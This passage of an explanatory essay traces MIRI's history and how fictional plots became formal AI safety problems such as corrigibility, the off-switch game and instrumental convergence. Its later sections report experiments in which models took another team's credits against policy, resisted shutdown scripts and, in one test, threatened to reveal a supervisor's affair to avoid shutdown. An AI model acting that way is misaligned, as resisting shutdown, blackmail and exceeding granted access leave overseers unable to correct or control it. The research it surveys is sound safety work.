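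The plan worked backwards from this goal. A seed AI would need more original programming than one team could manage, so volunteers would develop the core as open-source software. An industry that used early versions to find bugs and make software cheaper to write would attract volunteers and investment. A nonprofit institute would pay for the prototype and collect tax-deductible donations, and Yudkowsky hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. He also discussed how to present the singularity to different audiences, and suggested preparing to oppose or evade any regulation of AI.

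This closely matches the start of a promise-requirement cycle, which moves from a picture of a possible world to a list of functions and a budget. But in van Lente's cases, the people who made a promise had to persuade others, who then set conditions. Here one person made the promise, accepted it and wrote the requirements before any sponsor had asked for anything.

The plan also combined political ideas that transhumanists often kept apart. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied projects in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards. She read these visions in the context of the crisis and remaking of liberalism after the Second World War. She distinguished "Promethean", "spontaneous" and "scalar" posthuman futures, and found in them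 three liberal ideas of what drives history: the unlimited liberty of an individual remade by technology, the market's power to order knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term.

All three futures promise a grand cosmic destiny, but they differ on who or what brings it about. Like a believer in spontaneous order, Yudkowsky planned to rely on volunteers and profit-seeking firms, but he wanted them to produce one machine that would then decide what to do next. Taillandier's categories help explain why this combination seemed natural in California in 1999, though they can't be used to judge whether a seed AI was feasible.

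Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Earlier that year, people had begun discussing superintelligence and existential risk (the risk that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined) on a new mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level of a scale that ranks ideas about the future by how startling they are. The institute soon dropped its plan for an AI industry in favour of a private research team. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

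### From speed to safety

Accounts differ on when the institute began to care about safety. A reader commenting on its June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) wrote that its founders had wanted to bring about the singularity "with no concern for friendliness". But the institute's tax forms, as quoted in Timelines, list its purpose from 2000 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations fill in such forms after the year they cover, so the wording may have been written a little after the founding.

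Safety was on the agenda by June 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world, and described the design features that would make one benevolent. He also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and which differences its designers could control. At this stage the institute still meant to build such a machine, and friendliness was a specification for it.

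The larger change came in late 2002, by his own account. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he realized then that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they were coherent at all, would have been lethal. He had acknowledged the problem of friendliness the year before without really believing that he could fail. Now he decided that he was not ready to write code. He thought that admitting this would lose him respect among others trying to build general AI, who respected people who had code or at least claimed to need only funding. The documents of 1996 to 2000 support his description of his earlier views, though memoirs about learning from one's errors tend to make the turning point seem sharper than it was.

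Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on that essay. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things and would take longer than someone else would take to build the first powerful machine. Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. Much of the later argument between safety researchers and AI companies repeats this disagreement.

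The institute's official purpose changed more slowly. In 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and foster a research community. In 2010 the institute added the goal of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013 building such an AI had become the last goal listed, and the institute would do it only "as necessary".

Van Lente's theory does not obviously account for a reversal like this one. The engineers he describes might find that a membrane would not work, but they did not conclude that a working membrane would kill everybody. Yudkowsky still pictured much the same machine and runaway self-improvement, but he now expected probable disaster instead of salvation. The requirement therefore changed from building a seed AI quickly to knowing in advance what goals it would have.

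### The scenario without the robots

The institute needed money and able people, and found both in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it moved in 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations. Yudkowsky's guess about who would fund the institute was more accurate than his guess about 2005. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, took place at Stanford in May 2006. Thiel opened the second Summit the next year with a party for about a hundred people at his house, where a writer for Reason met him (*"Technology Is at the Center"*).

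Recruitment was less direct. In 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that he hoped to write a book about rationality to attract "extremely bright programmers". The idea became a long series of blog posts and then, in 2009, the forum LessWrong, which the institute called a key place for recruiting.

The institute found it harder to gain credibility with specialists, which Joly considers essential to a promise. The word "Singularity" in its name did not help. The magazine Maisonneuve (2010) described "a loose movement assembled under a tent called the Singularity", best known through the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his vision of intelligence spreading out to wake the universe. That same year, the institute tried to distance itself from such visions. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they were interested in "rational analyses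 of AI risks, not storytelling". Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would resent their low status and rebel.

They argued instead that many AIs will tend to maximise some goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials. A superintelligent AI could therefore take resources that people need to live, without bearing them any ill will. (The thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips has the same logic.) Such an AI might also behave well until it was strong enough, because being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goal.

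Unlike the stories, this argument doesn't need a machine with human emotions, and a critic can attack it one step at a time. But it kept the speed and stakes of the old scenario. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognised that a self-improving AI would slow down once it had made the easiest improvements. They still expected a rapid rise, partly because spare hardware might be available to run many copies, and partly because humans are "possibly the dumbest species" able to build a technological civilisation. These are reasons to take a sudden explosion seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. Yudkowsky and colleagues also wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion "the technological singularity", a usage that drops Vinge's point about the limits of foresight.

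Ben Goertzel was the institute's director of research until 2010. That October, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) complained that to find a clear argument for the institute's central claim, one "has to construct it oneself". In his reconstruction, an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast, and would then probably have values that left no place for people. He thought the reasoning made sense given the premises, but he did not accept them. Users of LessWrong also saw the need for a proper statement of the argument. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* is an outline for one, with a heading for the guidelines of the journal *Minds and Machines* and a reading list that includes blog posts such as "Recursion, Magic".

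Meanwhile, fiction was still bringing people in. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction through which several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent safety researchers credit the story, along with his essays, with their decision to join the field. Fiction also drew on the institute's plans, which were the model for the "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010).

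In May 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell explained why it would not recommend the institute to donors. That December the institute sold the Summit, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that "Singularity" had acquired "unsavory connotations." He told readers to forget the word and then explained the issue in terms of Good's intelligence explosion instead. In April the academic press Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume of essays and commentaries on that idea, with chapters by MIRI researchers.

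*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, reached a wide public. Bostrom was a research adviser to MIRI, which contributed substantially to the book, according to Timelines. The book still used storytelling, opening with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl to raise before working out how to tame one. In January 2015, the new Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director later that year, called it the turning point at which top academics began to focus on the risk.

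It is hard to say how much of this was due to Bostrom. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had already mentioned Friendly AI in its 2009 edition. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples, was also advancing quickly by 2014 and might have made computer scientists uneasy even without a book. Still, Bostrom's book gave them an account they could cite instead of a mailing list.

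### Research for a machine that did not exist

The assumed scenario had strong implications for what MIRI's researchers should study. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that a self-improving AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, none of which could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. Ordinary testing would not be enough, so they wanted something closer to proof. Nobody can prove how an agent's actions will turn out in the world, but they thought it might be possible to prove what the agent is trying to do. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might establish that it searches for winning positions, though not that it will beat Kasparov.

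They next asked whether an agent's aims would survive when it rewrote itself. They argued that most aims would, and compared the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. The difficulty was choosing the right aims at the start, since human values are complicated and people cannot list them by introspection. This gave theorists specific tasks. One was to look for designs that modify themselves while keeping stable goals, starting from "Gödel machines", theoretical programs that make provably optimal improvements to themselves under certain assumptions. Another was to develop decision theories, or rules for choosing actions, that an agent would keep when it rewrote itself.

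In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky described MIRI's strategy as gathering people "who can plot all the theoretical problems between here and there". This is a good short description of how promises become requirements. MIRI cut back its public outreach and held nine workshops on logic, probability and reflection between 2012 and 2016.

A 2015 workshop was titled "Vingean Reflection", after the problem of how an agent can have justified confidence in a successor that is more intelligent than itself and whose actions it cannot predict in detail. This is recognisably the problem in Campbell's letter, with a program in place of the author. MIRI's version is more hopeful, because the program does not have to work out its successor's thoughts if it can show that the successor has the right aims.

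However, MIRI worked in an odd order, designing safeguards for an intelligence explosion before anyone had carefully analysed whether it would happen or how fast. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that there had been very little attempt to treat Good's thesis formally. Starting early is defensible because a remedy might take decades to find, but it meant that the requirements for the safeguards rested on a premise nobody had carefully checked.

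The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its technical research. It gave another $3.75 million the following year, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's paper "Logical Induction" very positively. "Logical Induction" describes how an idealised reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved. Van Lente's engineers could test a membrane, but a mathematical result like this can be correct and still have no bearing on the machines people build.

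By then deep learning had become the dominant approach in AI. Programmers do not write down a neural network's goals, and its behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical values set in training, so nobody could inspect it the way Yudkowsky and colleagues had imagined for Deep Blue. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning systems. In July 2017 it largely set that agenda aside because two of the researchers had left and another was on leave. That same month Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, presented the case for MIRI's older work and explained why he found other approaches more promising, such as having AI learn from humans how to reason.

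MIRI began new lines of research in 2017 and announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private by default. Its 2019 fundraiser brought in about $600,000, down from $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI suggested that secrecy had made its work harder for donors to judge, but it also blamed lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law. In December 2020 it reported that progress had been slow and that it needed to change its approach.

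In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy, aimed at an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (making AI act in accordance with human values) in time, though it continued some technical research. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI, and favours building the legal and technical means to enforce a halt. In 1999, by contrast, Yudkowsky was planning how to get round regulation, and in 2010 he and his colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce.

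The promise-requirement cycle fits worst here. Researchers who promise a benefit and do not deliver it usually lose support, as the promoters of pig organs did. But when people who warn of a disaster fail to find a remedy, the disaster looks more likely. MIRI could report that its main research programme had fallen short and present this as grounds for greater alarm. That inference may be correct if the danger is real and the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks, but it means disappointing research did not count against the original scenario.

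### The field as its critics see it

The field had outgrown MIRI by 2022, when Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues began to study its "epistemic culture", or how its members produce and come to accept knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, lists the four sites they studied as web forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, held together because building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A student might read a forum, take career advice from people who write there, and win a prize for answering a question raised there.

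Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long noticed a small, tightly clustered group at AI events, and that she began her study to see what would happen when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started funding it. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching and did not look into the funder's ideas. Other people told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. Van Lente's "social world" formed around membranes in a similar way, but its members had to share an expectation, and some of the people Ahmed knew seem to have joined without sharing one.

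Her team's four sites are useful for studying how ideas circulate, but less useful for showing how much the community shaped its members' views, since people who already feared superintelligence would be the most likely to go there. Although the study criticizes insularity, it appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, explained that reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too general, which the editors took as a sign that computer scientists discourage criticism of their own community.

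Émile Torres, another contributor and a former member of the movement, went further in the same conversation, saying that without transhumanism and related ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI [artificial general intelligence] right now". DeepMind's founders had a history in these circles, which is good evidence of influence. The case that AGI would almost certainly not be under discussion without these ideologies is much weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 about "the dominance of the machine", and Turing and Good gave similar warnings even earlier, Turing in 1951 and Good in his 1958 IBM lecture.

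Safety researchers accept much of the description but defend some of their habits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too long for such a fast-moving field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was easier to work with people he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected less flattering reasons for avoiding academic publication, including that researchers don't know how to write machine learning papers. Transformer, whose main funder is also one of the field's largest funders, concluded that the insularity could become a liability.

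There is also some evidence that the community can change its mind about what matters. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track how its members wrote about risk, and found that they turned towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT was released in 2022. It also found that they didn't split into camps, since most authors wrote about the whole range of risks. This counts against the idea of a closed group fixed on one scenario, although a group can broaden its subjects and still listen mainly to its own members.

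## Turning story plots into formal research problems

Storytellers asked how a program could trust a more intelligent successor before MIRI did. Researchers have also drawn research problems from stories about a magic servant who obeys too literally and a computer that will not let anyone switch it off. The machine that turns the world into paperclips began as a philosopher's illustration, and researchers have since proved theorems about it.

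A plot can depend on one memorable character and a run of bad luck. To study the same danger, researchers have to specify what the machine can do, what its goal is and what counts as failure, so that others can change one of these and see whether the result still holds. They usually discard the character's emotions and the author's moral.

### The servant who obeys too literally

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used the fable first to argue that people may understand a fast machine only when it is too late to intervene, just as the boy might have drowned while searching his master's library for the right charm. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before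 learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener then noted that magic in such tales is literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. Wiener compared this to a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

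The war game shows how the failure happens more clearly than the fable, because in it a machine learns to raise a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. Learning machines already existed, and Wiener reported that a checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", restrict robots to prevent trouble. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless this breaks the First Law, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. The laws were useful to Asimov because they failed in interesting ways. In "Runaround", each law is reasonable, but their relative weights cause trouble. Somebody casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. Its makers have strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive,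 so the order and the danger balance, and the robot runs in circles around the pool.

Wilks considers Asimov's laws too simple, and notes that a rule against killing doesn't help a driverless car that must hit somebody. Asimov's plots test the rules, but an author chooses the failure and can ensure that a character solves it by the end.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues stated the problem more generally. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, and they distinguished the one an agent maximises from the one its programmers meant to give it. An agent that searches widely may find outcomes that score well on the first and badly on the second. Their example, which did not require superintelligence, was an evolutionary program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of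 the resulting designs met the letter of the specification by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) shows that several organisations had put the problem on their research agendas by 2018. DeepMind and OpenAI had divided it into smaller parts, such as unwanted side effects and "reward gaming", in which a system raises its score without doing the intended work. Wiener's influence on this work is uncertain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, treats the overlap between his paper and the forum's own discussions as striking, which suggests that at least some readers there had arrived at the problem independently.

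Recent evidence on real models fits the fable only loosely. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of credit. The model can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take another team's credits without the approval the finance department requires. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

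The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), counting some versions in which the rules allowed it. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official route open, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, the figure rose to 37 of 210. In one of these runs, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

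Unlike the apprentice's broom, which was never told when to stop, these models had written limits. The researchers confirmed 83 of the shortcuts by reading the transcripts. In 69 of these, the model had opened the policy, or another document setting out the limit, before it acted. This is closer to "Runaround" than to Wiener's fable, because the task conflicted with the rule and some models gave the task more weight. The study is only indirect evidence about misspecified goals, since it did not examine what the models' training had rewarded.

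### The machine that won't let anyone switch it off

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, learns by lip-reading that two astronauts may disconnect it, and starts killing the crew. It later pleads for its life and says it is afraid. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nevertheless counted the film among those with "subtler and more rational" machines, unlike *Terminator*, whose robots hunt people down. Researchers left out HAL's fear but kept its stated reason for the killings, which requires no hostility: the mission matters, and a disconnected computer cannot carry it out.

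*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) is an early proposal that reads partly like a thriller. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal, but the AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong therefore proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares and colleagues replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and called the wider property they wanted corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too. The simplest design gives the agent one reward for its ordinary work and another for shutting down once somebody presses the button.

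Soares and colleagues proved that rewarding an agent for shutting down on request fails if the reward is too low or too high. Suppose the agent gets 10 for its work or 4 for shutting down, and the programmers are as likely to press the shutdown button as not. It then averages 7 by leaving the button alone. If it can disable the button while losing only 1, it gets 9, so it disables the button. With a shutdown reward of 16, the agent averages 13 by leaving the button alone but gets 16 by making sure somebody presses it, even if that requires doing something alarming. At exactly 10, the agent gains nothing by interfering, which is Armstrong's indifference. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working, and Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions.

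They doubted that simply adding penalties for deception would work, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They wrote that if a toaster design burns the bread, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element.

Researchers are still developing the idea of indifference. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose at random between a two-step run and a five-step run, no matter how many more coins the longer run offered, so making it safer also makes it less useful.

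*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes the story in a different way. The robot's only goal is to benefit a human, but it is unsure what would benefit her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

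| Robot's choice | Result if the action is good (0.6) | Result if the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would harm her. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot always has such a reason if the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. Their result resembles a standard one in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the human's choice. HAL, by contrast, is sure of its mission, so it learns nothing from the astronauts' wish to disconnect it.

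The result also requires the human to be a good judge. If she chooses wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*q*, so the robot does better to switch itself off if she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*q*, so the robot bypasses her if her error rate exceeds about 18%. Bypassing the human can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and describes the specific patterns in the original paper as typically unrealistic.

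The human's choice must also be the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot could learn them in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve these problems by making the robot extremely unsure of what she wants, because it would then be of little use.

The hardest assumption to guarantee seems to be that the programmers have described the robot's uncertainty correctly. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the robot's model of what is valuable can remove its incentive to obey. If the programmers in the example had left out the −20, the robot would expect a guaranteed gain of 10 and would treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake. Soares and colleagues had already described a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise people's "internal satisfaction"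 might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The human can correct the robot's estimates but not its definition of a good outcome, so the proposed solution to HAL still has the problem of the sorcerer's apprentice.

Experiments on real models have found high rates of resistance to shutdown, but the rates depend on how the instructions are worded. In a 2026 study that Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero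 for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. They also stopped when told why they were being shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

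Much of the behaviour in these results looks like a conflict between an order to finish the problems and a vague order to stop. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, because Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after Schlatter and colleagues told it to allow shutdown even in the middle of a task. The results don't match the film, and they don't test the off-switch game, since nobody measured whether the models were unsure of what people wanted.

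A test that Anthropic reported in 2025 is much closer to HAL's story. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The resemblance to fiction is a weakness of the test, because a model may be playing the role the plot seems to suggest. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their office tasks partly to avoid this problem.

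*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of autonomous AI agents, accepts that researchers can produce shutdown resistance on demand in models from several companies. It also notes that this evidence is limited because the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody has real-world base rates. It adds that a model's output can do nothing until a surrounding program executes it. HAL controlled the ship's doors, but engineers can put a model's off switch in separate software, as long as they don't give the model the means to change that software.

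### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) used paperclips to illustrate how arbitrary a machine's goals could be. A superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper, Bostrom suggested that such a machine could come about if a well-meaning team made a serious mistake in designing its goals. It would then turn the Earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. Wilks likened this to the sorcerer's apprentice and did not find it remotely plausible. In both stories a task is carried out to excess, but Bostrom's machine also defends itself and seizes resources without being told to.

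Yudkowsky and colleagues briefly explained both in 2010, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already derived them from a theory of rational choice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the previous year, argued that even a chess-playing robot could behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
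2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles for ever.
3. A system that can modify itself will remove such flaws. According to a theorem in economics, it will end up acting as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function.
4. A robot that is off plays no chess, so the robot will try to stay on. It will also protect its goal, much as Gandhi would refuse the pill.
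5. It will also try to acquire resources, which help with almost any goal.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a conflict in which a system might gain by adopting a new desire for revenge and showing it to deter its opponent. But he found the central point so obvious that he wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. He derived self-protection from the goal of playing chess, while Asimov had to give it to his robots as a separate law.

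Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divided the idea behind the paperclip story into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The paperclips are needed only to illustrate the first claim, since a machine with almost any other goal could illustrate the second.

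Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objected early on that the argument does not fit real chess programs, whose goals mean nothing outside the space of moves they search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which cannot represent an off switch. It doesn't refute Omohundro, who was describing systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the world, but it shows how much the argument's first step assumes about the system.

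Later researchers moved from examples like the chess robot to theorems. Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, press it itself, or leave it alone. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects.

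Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, building on work by Alexander Turner and others, asked how a trained agent would behave in an unfamiliar situation. They assumed that training determines the agent's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. A patient agent will head for whichever lasting state has the highest reward. If shutdown is one of ten such states, it has the highest reward in only about one in ten of the possible reward functions. The more alternatives there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

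Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A person who has learned not to steal goats does not need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes, and current models also apply lessons to new cases, though imperfectly. This seems a strong objection to the theorem, but it leaves open how well models would apply such lessons to shutdown requests, which may be rare in their training.

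Thorstad's reply to Thornley is less decisive. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An artificial agent might likewise take a shutdown request as evidence of danger, or care about respecting it. The first possibility depends on the assumptions of the off-switch game, and the second assumes that designers have made the agent care. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that future agents will lack these qualities, but the opposite is also unproven, so the dispute is largely about who has the burden of proof.

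Thorstad also finds a gap in the informal argument. An agent may have several goals, including human welfare, and self-preservation could conflict with some of them. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve. The argument needs further premises about what agents value, and how strongly, to show that most would resist shutdown even when their actions threatened humanity.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used office tasks to test one part of instrumental convergence, whether models take a step more often because it is useful. When the rules permitted a shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in fewer than 1% if it did not. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding a threat to the existence of the project or system barely changed the rate. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude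 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

The difference between useful and useless shortcuts fits the formal claim to a limited extent. The models sometimes took extra resources or tampered with shutdown controls, without being told to, because this helped them finish a job. But each run had a single short task, so the study cannot show that the same behaviour would serve most final goals. The researchers also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests, the trait that makes the paperclip machine dangerous.

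## Putting dates on the singularity

By Vinge's definition, nobody can foresee what follows the singularity, but people can still estimate when it will arrive. An astronomer can similarly work out when a probe will cross the edge of a black hole without knowing what happens to it inside. Vinge's forecasts concern only the cause of the singularity, machines more intelligent than people. He was also more certain that the singularity would happen than how it would happen. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he wrote in his 1983 column that the technical process "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important".

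Fisher and Severini trace this kind of forecast back to the historian Henry Adams. Adams started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended the pattern into a "Law of Acceleration" that also covered thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

That year has passed, and so has the deadline Good set in 1965, when he wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Because he gave only a probability, one miss doesn't refute his forecast, but it was wrong by at least a quarter of a century.

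In 1993, Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty-year period ended in 2023, and 2030 is four years away.

Vinge's range is close to one that computer scientists discussed at a workshop in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. If computing power doubles every two years, that gap closes in about 20 years, while the ten-billionfold gap that Vinge had allowed for closes in about 66. Disagreement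 about how much computing a neuron does could therefore move the date by more than four decades, even before accounting for the time needed to develop the software.

Ray Kurzweil set the best-known date, 2045, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He predicted that by 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation, and that by 2045 their computing power would be about a billion times that of all human brains combined. He argued that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but that a successor then takes over, so overall growth stays exponential. Critics such as the physicist Paul Davies replied that exponential growth never lasts. Even if the trend holds, it only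 predicts how much computing power machines will have in 2045, and a separate argument is needed to show that this would change human life beyond recognition.

### What would count as arrival

People can score a forecast only if they can agree on whether the event has happened, and there is no agreed test for the singularity. Forecasters therefore predict something easier to check, but each substitute omits part of the original idea.

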